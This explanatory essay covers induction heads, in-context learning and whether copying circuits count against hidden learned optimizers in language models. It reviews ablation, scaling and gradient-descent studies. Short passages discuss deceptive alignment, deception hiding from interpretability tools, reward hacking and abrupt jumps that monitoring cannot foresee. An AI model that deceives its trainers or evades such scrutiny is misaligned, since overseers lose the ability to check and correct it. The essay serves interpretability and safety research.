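The explanation is partly arithmetic. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 nats at token 50 to 3.6 at token 500, and a large model's falls from 3.0 to 2.6. The large model is far better, but both losses fall by 0.4 nats, so the two models have the same score. Anything a large model infers from the first sentence or two, such as the genre or the author, improves its predictions at both positions, so the improvement cancels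 out. It is still odd that the later gains are so nearly equal, which the group called "strange" rather than "shocking".

The mechanism could also change while the score stays flat. Reducing the loss by a nat is presumably harder when the loss is already low, so a well-trained model may need additional mechanisms just to keep its score at 0.4. For this reason, the group considered its case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training. Since GPT-3's benefit from worked examples often grew with model size, the score can't measure everything people mean by in-context learning.

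### Smeared keys

Observation alone couldn't rule out a common cause, so the group changed the architecture to make induction easier. An ordinary one-layer model can't perform induction in general because the key at each position contains nothing about the token before it. In the modified models, each head blends the two:

k_j ← s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1), where s = σ(α).

Here k_j is the key at position j, α is a number learned for each head in training, and σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. The first key in the text is unchanged. The group called the resulting keys "smeared keys".

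Suppose the sequence is D A B C A and, as before, a match between two tokens scores 5 and anything else scores 0. If a head learns s = 0.1, the key at B is nine-tenths A's key, so the final A's query gives it a score of 4.5. The two positions that hold A score only 0.5 and the others score 0, so B gets about 94% of the attention. Smearing affects only the keys, so the head copies B, and a single layer does what otherwise takes a previous-token head and an induction head.

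If induction is the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper ones might do so sooner because they no longer have to build the first half of the circuit. If induction is only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fit the first prediction. One-layer models gained in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and two-layer models gained it earlier than usual.

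Such a test adds to the evidence from removing heads from a finished model. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out, removal shows that a head is necessary at that point in training, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. However, Olsson and colleagues ran this experiment only on models with one or two layers, and smearing also gives heads information about neighboring tokens that they could use for other purposes. The experiment most directly establishes that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump, and Olsson and colleagues accordingly described induction heads as the "minimal mechanism" for it.

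### Removing heads

The group considered ablation its best evidence. In each of more than 50,000 tests, it removed one head from a trained model by setting the head's output to zero, then measured how the losses changed. It kept all attention weights at their values from a normal run, as in the two-run analysis from 2021. The change in loss reflects what the head contributes to predictions directly or through the content of later heads' outputs, but not its effect on where those heads attend. The tests should therefore capture little of a previous-token head's part in induction, which is mainly to steer another head's attention.

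In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning. The group's explanation is that some tokens can be predicted both from ordinary word statistics and from repetition. When heads that use word statistics are removed, repetition has more to contribute, so the drop in loss from early to late tokens grows even though the model's predictions get worse overall.

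In an attention-only model, the heads' contributions very nearly add up (with attention held fixed), so removing heads one at a time is a fair way to measure how much each contributes. This is harder in a model with MLPs. An MLP might be able to use information from either of two heads and work almost as well with one of them missing, in which case each removal would make both heads look unimportant. Removing a head can also disturb the MLPs after it even if the head had no useful role. For small models with MLPs, the group therefore called the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The group also couldn't explain two results. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head had the opposite effect from the usual one, and in the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had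 an effect much like reversing the phase change.

The full-scale models have no ablations because these would have taken too much computation. A complete set requires running the model on 10,000 texts for every head in every snapshot. The largest model has 1,600 heads, compared with 32 in the smallest full-scale model, and each run takes about a thousand times as much computation. So the best evidence covers only models with up to six layers, and removing heads from larger models was left to later researchers.

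### Heads that translate and match templates

Literal repetition seems too narrow to explain most of what large models learn from a prompt. To address this, Olsson and colleagues took three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model that attend like induction heads on random text, and examined how they behaved on more interesting text. One did little more than repeat earlier names and phrases.

Another head processed a sentence about a temple in English, then French, then German. As the model went through the German version, the head attended to the word in the earlier versions that came next in meaning. Its attention moved back and forth a little because word order differs between the languages. It didn't always directly raise the probability of the right German word, which the group attributed to later layers completing the translation. The head scored only 0.20 on the copying test, compared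 with 0.89 for the literal copier, so it only marginally qualifies as an induction head under the definition's second condition.

The last example used lines that each contained two words and a number. The number was 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a color and an animal, and 3 for a color and a fruit. At the colon before each number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, compared with about a quarter if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and largely skipped "grey bird", even though that line also contains "bird". Copying the number from a line of the same type solves the task, so the head does something close to learning a simple rule from examples.

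The group called this fuzzy completion. A fuzzy induction head finds an earlier pair A* B*, where A* resembles the current token A, and predicts a B that resembles B*. The resemblance can be in meaning, as with translations, or in category, as with months. The circuit that handles exact matches can do this unchanged. If earlier layers have added similar codes to "April" and "January", a head that compares those codes will match the two words, and the copying half can pass on an equally abstract code for later layers to turn into a word.

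This explanation is plausible, but the group couldn't trace the steps in the weights of a model that size. Researchers also went looking for these examples. They show that heads capable of literal induction can do more than that, but not how much of in-context learning works this way.

### How strong the authors judged their case

Two further arguments rest mainly on reasoning. The first is that induction heads must contribute something to in-context learning in any model that has them, because copying what followed the closest earlier match is a nearest-neighbor method, and such methods improve with more examples. In two-layer attention-only models, the only other candidate is plain copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and don't show the improvement.

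The other argument extends the findings from small models to large ones. Models of every size go through the phase change, form induction heads and end up with about the same score. If the mechanism were different in large models, one might expect some sign of it in these measurements. But large models have many more heads, and so more room for other circuits that combine heads across layers. If all such circuits form during the phase change, induction heads could account for only a minority of the improvement in models above a certain size, and the curves would look the same.

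The group rated each argument for each kind of model. These are its ratings for the claim that induction heads produce *most* in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the phase change | medium | medium | medium |
| Smeared keys | medium | medium | weak |
| Ablation | strong | medium | no data |
| Examples of abstract heads | not rated | not rated | plausibility only |
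| Known mechanism | weak | not rated | not rated |
| Similarity across sizes | not rated | not rated | analogy only |
| Overall | strong | medium | medium |

The group rated the overall evidence that induction heads produce *some* in-context learning as strong for both kinds of small model and medium for full-scale models. The medium rating seems generous, because it rests only on correlation across a few snapshots, which a common cause would explain well. In a short discussion of safety, the group added that it had seen no evidence of learned optimizers.

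### Why the change is abrupt

Most measures of a language model improve gradually during training, and Olsson and colleagues had no theory of why in-context learning improves abruptly. Part of the answer may be that an induction head has several parts that are of little use separately. Suppose a circuit's output is the product of three strengths a, b and c, and training reduces the loss (1 − abc)². The slope of the loss with respect to a has size 2(1 − abc)bc, which is about 0.02 when all three strengths are 0.1 and about 0.44, or 22 times as steep, when they reach 0.5. The loss therefore hardly changes for a long time and then falls quickly.

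Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that an induction head formed in a trained network mainly through the growth of three numbers. The network has two attention layers with one head each. It reads a list of labelled items and must supply the label for one of them when that item appears again. The researchers proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have certain symmetries, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, each measured by one number, however large the model is. In practice, three of the 19 numbers grew large, and the loss fell as they grew. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the repeated item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the head formed in nearly the same way and slightly faster.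 They also proved that the three emerge in a fixed order, in a total time that grows with the square of the list's length.

The previous-token step can also appear suddenly by itself. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a one-layer network that has to output the previous token at each position. They asked which attention pattern best balances fitting the training data against keeping the weights small, and how this depends on the amount of data. One candidate pattern spreads attention evenly over the whole text, and the other puts it all on the previous token.

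With standard softmax attention, the two patterns sit at the bottom of separate valleys in the quantity that training minimizes. More data deepens the previous-token valley. In the researchers' main example, it became the deeper of the two at about 300 training sequences, and the best solution jumped to it. Physicists call this kind of jump a first-order transition, as when ice melts, so the result supports the 2022 analogy to a phase change. The researchers then removed the softmax, which leaves a simpler design called linear attention. There the network first learned to spread its attention evenly and then shifted gradually to the previous token. Networks they trained in the ordinary way matched both predictions.

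Lavie and colleagues conclude that nobody could anticipate the jump in the softmax version by monitoring the model. This matters for safety if dangerous abilities arise in the same way, but the result covers only half of one small circuit, in a single-layer network trained on an artificial task. They say that adding the second layer might change the character of the transition.

### What determines when it comes

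A change that gives no warning can still be predictable from the training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied how many stretches of text a model sees per update (the batch size, B) and how many tokens each stretch contains (the context size, C). The number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form was close to

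N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size made no significant difference. With 16 stretches of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size raises the token count by 55% but lowers the number of updates by 23%, since each update uses twice as much text.

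The formula is less accurate for the small models of 2022. They trained on about a million tokens per update, in sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. For those settings the formula predicts roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues reported 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap may come from a difference in definition, because the formula predicts when the rise starts. The slow increase in the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens probably also delayed the change.

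In ordinary text, induction heads form in fewer updates when the context is longer, which appears to conflict with the proof that formation time grows with the square of the list's length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study that used an artificial task. A longer context makes the right precedent harder to find, which slows learning. But in natural text it also brings more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, and these effects seem to outweigh the slowdown.

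Induction heads need repetition in the training text to form. They never formed in models trained on natural text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. However, Tom Lieberum reported in a comment on the 2022 paper that models learned induction from artificial data with a context of only four tokens, so the short context itself isn't the obstacle. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text generated from English word-pair statistics, controlling how often a token came up again after an earlier pair (frequency) and how often the same token followed it again (reliability). Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.9, so that copying an earlier pair was seldom possible but usually right. They didn't form when the two values were swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs.

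Changing the data also affects in-context learning. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each piece of training text had contributed to forming particular heads in four small Pythia models (14 to 160 million weights). The most influential pieces were full of repetition, such as LaTeX and XML code and one meaningless string repeated over and over. Induction heads formed later when the researchers retrained the models without these pieces, which were at most 10% of the total, and earlier when they repeated those pieces. Removing or repeating randomly chosen text had no such effect. In-context learning rose and fell along with the heads.

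Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that the heads and in-context learning are linked. It is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but repetitive text could also train other mechanisms that use context, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of induction heads. The influential pieces of text mainly affected how quickly the change happened, since all the models eventually reached similar induction scores. The scores still rose noticeably when the researchers ignored 95% of the text.

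Fittschen and colleagues also tracked the temporary advantage of their network whose layers had already been trained on English. Its advantage in perplexity peaked at about 30%, while it was the only network with induction heads. Most of this advantage disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words, just as an ordinary network formed its own induction heads. Another network started with layers trained on sequences of nested and crossing brackets, which had produced no induction heads. It also had an early advantage, of about 15%, before any of the networks had formed induction heads, so some early gains have other causes.

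They also trained one set of random starting weights three times, with different token codes, data order and tokenizers. Induction heads formed in every run, but no head became an induction head in more than one of them.

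## Two readings in 2022 of what the copying circuit showed

Olsson and colleagues wrote only a few sentences about learned optimizers. They noted a concern that in-context learning might work through one, but their results suggested that the main mechanism, "at least in small models", is induction heads. They added that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers." Near the start of the paper, however, they called in-context learning "an obvious future mechanism" for hidden optimization, whether or not it already worked that way.

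The two statements are compatible, since what a group saw in its own models doesn't limit what later models might do. But readers could conclude that the paper counts against a hidden optimizer, because a simple circuit now explains the ability that had made people suspicious, or that the models were too small, and the tests too narrow, for the paper to settle the matter. A reading-group notice from Oregon State University included only the more reassuring statement, that the paper found no evidence of mesa-optimization contributing to in-context learning, with no mention of small models.

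In-context learning could cause trouble even without an optimizer. Olsson and colleagues point out that in-context learning makes a model's behavior after a long prompt harder to anticipate. A prompt that only locates something the model already learned to do could still produce behavior that nobody wanted or expected.

### How a simple explanation counts against an optimizer

When an effect has two possible causes, evidence for one usually makes the other less likely. A wet lawn suggests rain, but less so once you learn that the sprinkler was on. Statisticians call this explaining away. In 2020, the main reason to suspect that GPT-3 contained an optimizer was that the model got better as it read more text, although its weights were frozen. Induction heads produce that kind of improvement in small models, and researchers can trace the process step by step.

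Nothing in those steps looks like an optimizer under the 2019 definition, which requires a search for whatever scores high on an objective. An induction head does score every earlier position, but the score measures only how well the token before that position matches the current one, like checking a name against the entries in a phone book. The head then copies the token that followed the match, rather than proposing several predictions, estimating how good each would be and keeping the best.

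Saanum (2025) reports that when a token has had several different successors, some induction heads also use what came before each earlier occurrence, and attend to the successors that help with prediction. This is a more selective way of choosing which earlier occurrence to use, but it can still work by matching alone.

The flat in-context learning score further supports the reassuring reading. In large models, the phase change comes only about 1 or 2% of the way through training. If an optimizer formed later in training and made models much better at using their context, the score should rise again. Instead it stays at about 0.4 nats, and Olsson and colleagues saw no second bump of the same kind in the loss. This is evidence against a late mechanism that greatly improves predictions across ordinary text, but not against one that only keeps the score from falling as the model gets better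 at predicting tokens early in the context.

But explaining away has a limit. Suppose that before anyone had seen in-context learning, there was a 10% chance that training would produce an optimizer and an independent 50% chance that it would produce good enough copying heads. Suppose also that either would be enough for in-context learning. The chance of at least one is 55%, so seeing in-context learning raises the chance of an optimizer to 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. Finding the copying heads then brings it back to 10%, but no lower than that.

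So a simple explanation cancels the evidence that in-context learning had provided for a hidden optimizer, but the other reasons to suspect one remain. Hubinger and colleagues had argued in 2019 that very diverse tasks favor networks that search, and that argument doesn't depend on what causes in-context learning. The finding would lower the chance of an optimizer below its starting point only if the finding were less likely in a network with an optimizer than in one without.

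### What the 2022 tests could have missed

The evidence from removing heads covers only models with up to six layers. For larger models, the group's preferred alternative explanation was that other heads that combine across layers form in the same window, though nobody knew what such heads would compute. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, cautiously called induction heads "a big part of the reason" that models can learn in context, leaving room for other mechanisms.

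Averages could hide an optimizer that matters for only a few tokens, though those might be the tokens people care about most. Suppose it lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand, such as the turning point of an argument or the last step of a calculation. This lowers the average loss by 0.002 nats, which is half a percent of the usual in-context learning score. The score comes from 10,000 texts. If the losses on single tokens typically vary by about 3 nats, an average over 10,000 of them has a random error of about 0.03 nats, or 15 times the effect.

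Olsson and colleagues made a related point in a footnote. Early in training, a model can greatly lower its loss by memorizing which tokens tend to follow each other. Later gains are smaller and need more sophisticated algorithms, and they could imagine that the last fractions of a bit would require human-level understanding of language. If so, the most sophisticated mechanisms might have the smallest effects on the loss, and measuring effects in nats would be a poor way to find them.

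The tests for individual heads were also narrow. In the copying test, the group gave a model 25 random tokens and measured how much each head directly raised the logit of the token it attended to, compared with the other tokens in the sample. In the prefix-matching test, the group repeated 25 random tokens four times and measured whether the head attended to the right places. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that induction is one of the few strategies that help to predict repeated random tokens. Both tests therefore give an optimizer almost nothing to do, and no result from either would identify one.

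In its models with more than 16 layers, the group found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, so they weren't induction heads. It listed them among its unexplained curiosities. These heads aren't evidence of an optimizer, since they might lower a token's logit just to keep the model from repeating itself. But an optimizer spread over many heads and MLPs could also look like a collection of parts that score oddly on tests for something else.

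Olsson and colleagues also discussed published results that seemed to conflict with their account. In some experiments by O'Connor and Andreas, models predicted slightly better when the context contained only nouns, even though removing the other words breaks up the sequences that an induction head would copy. Olsson and colleagues replied that the effect was small and appeared only when the models had been retrained on the altered text. That seems a fair answer, and the gaps in the tests are a better reason for doubt than this experiment.

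### Hubinger's response

Evan Hubinger responded to the work in December 2021, just after the first Anthropic paper came out along with a series of videos that already described the bump in the loss. He thought it was the most exciting progress in interpretability since earlier research on circuits in image models. He accepted induction heads as a basic building block of learning from context, but thought this mostly raised the further question of how they combine to produce the much more complex behavior of large models.

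Hubinger asked whether a network made only of induction heads, in many layers, could carry out any computation that a computer can. He also asked whether induction heads explain why language models often get stuck repeating themselves. Finally, he mentioned a neuron that tracks whether the next word should begin with a vowel, using cues in the text beyond the word "an", and asked how induction alone could produce it.

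These questions matter for the reassuring reading because simple parts can make up a complicated whole. A single logic gate doesn't search for anything, but a chess program runs on a great many of them. Showing that each induction head only matches and copies therefore doesn't show that a network built from them does no more than that. (It doesn't show the opposite either. Most things that people build from logic gates aren't optimizers.)

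Hubinger found the constant score extremely surprising and found it hard to believe that it was a full account, since large models plainly do more interesting things with their prompts than small ones. He suggested that there might be other phase changes later in training, or that what people call in-context learning might only be task recognition. Undiscovered phase changes would leave room for an optimizer to form, while task recognition would make one less necessary. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues offered a partial explanation, that large models gain most of their advantage in the first few tokens, where the score doesn't register it. The constant score is therefore weaker evidence for either side than it first appears.

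He also took the phase change as a precedent. Many stories about how AI could go wrong involve an abrupt change during training, and as far as he knew, this was the first time anyone had explained such a change at the level of circuits. He thought there might be more in future training runs, or even past ones, because this bump is easy to miss unless you look at the loss on individual tokens. One of his examples was a model becoming deceptive, meaning that it understands enough about its training to play along and so looks aligned when it isn't.

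Nanda shared the general concern and told AXRP that some "very alignment-relevant things might suddenly emerge." He mentioned Alexander Pan's finding that reward hacking can appear as models grow. In reward hacking, a system gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

But a sudden change in behavior can have gradual causes. Nanda had studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. It first memorized its training examples and much later abruptly began to solve new ones. Nanda worked out the network's algorithm and followed it through training. He found that the network had built the general method slowly while still relying on memorized answers, and that performance on new examples jumped only when the network discarded those answers. A measure based on the algorithm could therefore track progress before the jump.

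However, Nanda could design the measure only because he already understood the algorithm, and monitoring would have given no warning in the network that Lavie and colleagues later analyzed. The phase change is a good precedent for a capability appearing abruptly, but a poor one for deception. It comes early in training, in every model with more than one layer, and produces a copying circuit that helps with ordinary text. Unlike copying, deception would require a model to understand its own training.

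### Finding one circuit and ruling out another

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (June 2022) gave a clearer account of what the induction-head work had and hadn't achieved by distinguishing best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking some part of a model and understanding it, for example by working out what a particular head does. Worst-case transparency means being able to tell whether a model contains a certain kind of thing anywhere. In a contract, explaining one clause is a best-case task, while confirming that no clause lets the other side cancel is a worst-case one.

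The essay orders eight kinds of transparency roughly by difficulty. It cites the induction bump as perhaps the most prominent example of the second kind, a best-case understanding of training. The fourth kind includes detecting whether a non-deceptive model contains an algorithm such as optimization, and Hubinger saw very little progress there. He recommended auditing games, in which one side plants a flaw in a model and the other has to find it, because they force researchers to examine the whole model and not just the parts that are easiest to understand.

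A deceptive model would be even harder to interpret. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* warns that deception could remain in the parts researchers can't read, or in interactions between parts they can read. A model that knew about the interpretability tools might also avoid thinking about deception very often. Nanda conceded that the matrix methods of the 2021 paper could also miss flaws that a system had deliberately hidden from them, though he didn't expect this to matter much for the networks of the time.

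By this standard, "we did not observe any evidence" is only a report of what a best-case investigation found. Hubinger argued that nobody yet had the tools to say that models don't contain an optimizer. He didn't treat the induction work as evidence that they do.

### A probability illustration

Some invented numbers show how far each reading can go. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that large language models contain a learned optimizer. Let p be the probability of a finding if they don't and q its probability if they do. After the finding, the chance of an optimizer is

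0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8p).

The following table applies this to two findings separately, starting from 20% each time.

| Finding | p (no optimizer) | q (optimizer) | Chance afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying explains most in-context learning in small models | 0.9 | 0.7 | 16% |
| Copying explains most in-context learning in large models | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5% |

The small-model finding changes the chance little because it would be unsurprising whether or not large models contain an optimizer. A model with two layers may have too few for an optimizer even if a model with a hundred layers contains one. The large-model finding changes the chance much more, assuming that an optimizer in a large model would usually do a good share of the in-context learning. If it would instead work only on rare tokens, q might be 0.6, and the chance would fall only to 14%. The argument about averages therefore weakens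 even the large-model finding, which would support the reassuring reading most.

The same method applies to the sentence about seeing no evidence. If the group's tests never raised a false alarm and had a 10% chance of revealing an optimizer in large models that contain one, finding nothing would lower the chance that such models contain one from 20% to 18%. If the tests had a 50% chance of revealing one, it would fall to 11%. Since the tests looked for matching and copying, 10% seems closer to their true sensitivity, and even that may be too high.

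People who began far apart would also remain apart. Someone who started at 50% would end at 44% after the small-model finding and at 18% after the large-model one. In 2022 only the small-model finding had good causal evidence, so the stronger reading was that the paper was too small in scale to settle the matter, though the reassuring reading was right about which result to look for next.

### Induction heads and preparation for later tokens

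Induction heads also came up in a separate argument about whether GPT-like models are myopic. A myopic predictor optimizes only its current prediction and would not make that prediction worse for the sake of anything later. Some people found the idea of myopic models comforting, since pursuing a long-term goal means accepting worse predictions now for results later. In a discussion under *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs*, one participant held that such models are myopic in their actions but not in their perception, and that action is what matters. In this view, they may think beyond the current token, but only to predict it better.

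Another commenter agreed about action but disagreed about the reason for thinking ahead, citing induction heads as a counterexample. The information that a previous-token head writes helps little in predicting the very next token. It is mainly useful later, when an induction head uses it to find a match. The network therefore uses some of its weights and computation at one position to prepare for a later one.

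Training produces this because the loss is summed over all positions, and later positions can use information computed at earlier ones. If a change to the weights makes one prediction worse by 0.01 nats but improves a later one by 0.05, gradient descent favors it. A model can therefore use some of its computation at the current token to improve later predictions instead of the immediate one.

However, the commenter didn't think a model would deliberately give a worse prediction than it could. Doing so would have no benefit in training, because a distorted prediction can't make later text easier to predict. The previous-token head thus supports later predictions without influencing the text that follows.

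## The third reading, in which copying is part of a learned optimizer

Both readings from 2022 treat copying and a hidden optimizer as competing explanations, so the more copying explains, the less reason there is to suspect an optimizer. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues offered a third reading in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023, first posted in December 2022). They agree that transformers copy from their context, but argue that copying is part of a learning algorithm that the network runs on its prompt, and that this algorithm is gradient descent, the method developers use to train the network. They write in the abstract that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", and cite Hubinger and colleagues for the idea.

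### Learning a rule from the prompt

Their experiments use a toy version of in-context learning similar to the one in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). Each prompt contains only numbers. It lists some inputs with their outputs, all of which follow the same hidden linear rule, and ends with an input whose output the model has to supply. If the inputs are single numbers, the rule is y = wx for some weight w. Garg and colleagues used inputs of 20 numbers, so their rules had 20 weights. The rule changes from one training prompt to the next, so the model has to work it out from the examples.

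They trained a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 design, with 9.5 million weights, only on such prompts. The natural baseline is least squares, which picks the rule with the smallest total squared error on the examples and is exact once there are as many examples as the rule has unknown weights. The model's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

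The model could not have done this by picking out a rule it remembered. It saw 32 million rules in training, and the researchers calculated that even the best of them for each new prompt would leave an error of about 0.2. Another model saw only 10,000 rules, the best of which would leave an error of about 0.5, and it still did about as well as the first. So pure task location, the suspicion about GPT-3's arithmetic, can't explain this result, at least if the "task" is the particular rule, though the model had learned in training that every prompt would call for a linear rule. Garg and colleagues also trained models on prompts from small neural networks and from decision trees, and these models matched or beat the standard methods for such problems. The researchers measured how well the models learned but left open which algorithm the models used.

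### A gradient step carried out by attention

To fit a rule by gradient descent, you start with a guess for the weight, measure the error on each example, and then shift the weight in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss is half the average squared error over N examples, and η is the step size, one step changes the weight by

Δw = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − w x_i) x_i.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.4. The weight changes by 0.2 × (2·1 + 4·2), which is 2. For the input 3, the new rule predicts 6. (The step size is chosen so that one step lands on the right answer. Usually it takes many.)

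Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one attention head can make the same prediction. They made two simplifications. Each token holds a whole example, input and output together, and the head has no softmax, so its attention weights are the raw products of query and keys. This is the linear attention of the previous-token experiments described earlier. Let the query and key matrices read only the inputs, let the value matrix read only the outputs, and scale the result by η/N. For a new input x_q, the head then computes

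(η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q).

With the numbers above, that is 0.2 × (2·3 + 4·6), which again gives 6. Gradient descent adds up the products of inputs and outputs to get a weight, then multiplies it by the new input. The head multiplies by the new input first and adds afterward, so the weight never appears in the network.

To take several steps, the network also has to track its errors. In the construction, the head updates the examples as well as the query, subtracting from each example's output what the new rule would predict for it. The next layer then fits the remaining errors. If the step size is 0.2 instead, the first layer predicts 0.1 × (2·3 + 4·6) = 3 for the query and reduces the two stored outputs from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The second layer adds 0.1 × (1·3 + 2·6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent would move the weight from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, which also predicts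 4.5. A stack of K layers can therefore carry out K steps.

### Copying as a special case

Suppose the inputs are symbols, each written as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own place. The product of two such lists is 1 if the symbols match and 0 if they don't. In the sequence A B C A, each token is an input and the token after it is its output, so the examples are (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), and the query is the final A. If the step size is 3, η/N is 1 and the head's sum is 1 × B + 0 × C + 0 × A. The head copies the token that followed the earlier A, as an induction head does. If A had come before B twice and before C once, with η/N still 1, the sum would be 2B + C. This favors B over C two to one, as would an induction head with no preference for recent positions.

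Von Oswald and colleagues themselves claim that an induction head can be understood as a specific case of in-context learning by gradient descent. The calculation with distinct symbols, which is plain arithmetic, makes that claim exact in the simplest case. They also describe gradient descent as a mechanism that differs significantly from induction heads. The two statements are consistent if the second means that the general algorithm can do things that copying can't.

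But the equivalence that makes an induction head look like an optimizer also makes one step of gradient descent look like a lookup. When the starting weight is zero, the errors on the examples are just the examples' outputs, so comparing predictions with the right answers only starts to matter at the second step.

Taking more than one gradient step matters most when the inputs overlap. Suppose the input (1, 0) has the output 1 and the input (0.6, 0.8) has the output 0. Each input's product with itself is 1, and their product with each other is 0.6. For the second input, a head that copies outputs in proportion to these products gives 0.6 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.6 instead of 0, because the second input partly matches the first. Another gradient step subtracts that 0.6 but introduces an error for the first input, and further steps converge on the right output for both. A fuzzy induction head, which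 matches similar tokens, cannot remove the interference this way. So evidence of repeated error correction would support the third reading much better than evidence of a single step.

### What training finds

The construction shows only that some setting of the weights carries out gradient descent. To find out whether training produces such a setting, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with inputs of 10 numbers and a new random rule each time. They then compared it on 10,000 new problems with one step of gradient descent, using the best step size they could find. The two had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions, and their predictions changed in nearly the same way when the query changed. Both got worse at the same rate when the inputs were larger than in training.

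Two networks can agree in all these ways and still compute their answers differently, so the researchers also compared their weights. After correcting for an arbitrary scale factor, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the resulting network had the same loss as either. This is good evidence that training had found the construction.

There may have been little else for training to find. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear self-attention can do no better than a single gradient step. Blaine, who had worked on machine perception for self-driving cars, made a similar point informally in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* (2023). One gradient step on a linear model is so simple that a layer of linear attention is almost bound to be able to represent it. Blaine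 still considered the one-layer experiment the best part of the paper, because the researchers had checked that the model learns this solution in training.

Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a modified algorithm, which they named GD++, fit them well. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer transforms the inputs by

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x,

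where I is the identity matrix, X holds all the example inputs and γ is a tuned number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose their squares add up to 9 in one direction and 1 in another. The step size has to be small enough for the first direction, which makes progress slow in the second, and even with the best choice each step reduces the error by only 20%. With γ = 0.08, the transformation multiplies the first direction by 0.28 and the second by 0.92. The sums of squares become about 0.71 and 0.85, and a single step can then remove about 91% of the error. Ten random examples never spread out quite evenly, so a correction of this kind is useful on most prompts.

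For a network that applied the same layer twice, GD++ needed one step size and one value of γ. For a network with five different layers, it needed a separate pair for each layer, or ten numbers in all. With these values, the algorithm's predictions matched the network's almost perfectly. But the averaging test failed in the five-layer case, because simple rescaling was no longer enough to combine the two sets of weights without raising the loss.

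Blaine suspected that the researchers had searched through algorithms until one fit, because switching to GD++ gave them several free parameters and Blaine had never heard of the method. The worry is reasonable but probably doesn't invalidate the result. If each of a layer's four matrices is 11 by 11, the five-layer network has about 2,400 weights, so GD++ describes its behavior very compactly with ten numbers. GD++ also matched the network's behavior on larger inputs than it had seen in training, where a fit that relied on spare parameters would probably fail. A reader of Blaine's post pointed out that GD++ closely resembles the known dynamics of gradient descent on linear regression, although in those dynamics the transformation acts on the weights.

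Blaine also asked why one-layer networks don't use GD++ if it works better. The construction suggests that they can't benefit from it, because a layer's changes to the inputs take effect only in the next layer. The failed averaging test seems to me a more serious problem, because it leaves only behavioral evidence for the result in deeper networks.

### Larger models and other algorithms

The algorithm that standard transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, most closely match depends on their depth. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained such models on linear rules with eight weights and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though even that match was poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, a form of least squares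 that also favors small weights. Models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares.

When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the large models shifted toward ridge regression by about the right amount. For a single weight, ridge regression gives

w = Σ x_i y_i / (Σ x_i² + λ),

where λ should be larger when the data are noisier. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the weight is 10/5 = 2 if λ is 0 and 10/6, or about 1.67, if λ is 1. In every noise setting, the λ that best described the model was also the one that gives the best possible predictions on average.

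Gradient descent that starts from zero and runs long enough reaches the least-squares answer. A deep model that matches least squares may therefore have taken many gradient steps, or it may have computed the answer by a formula. Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers can do either. For ridge regression, their trained models needed less space than the construction in their proof, which suggests that training had found a more efficient method.

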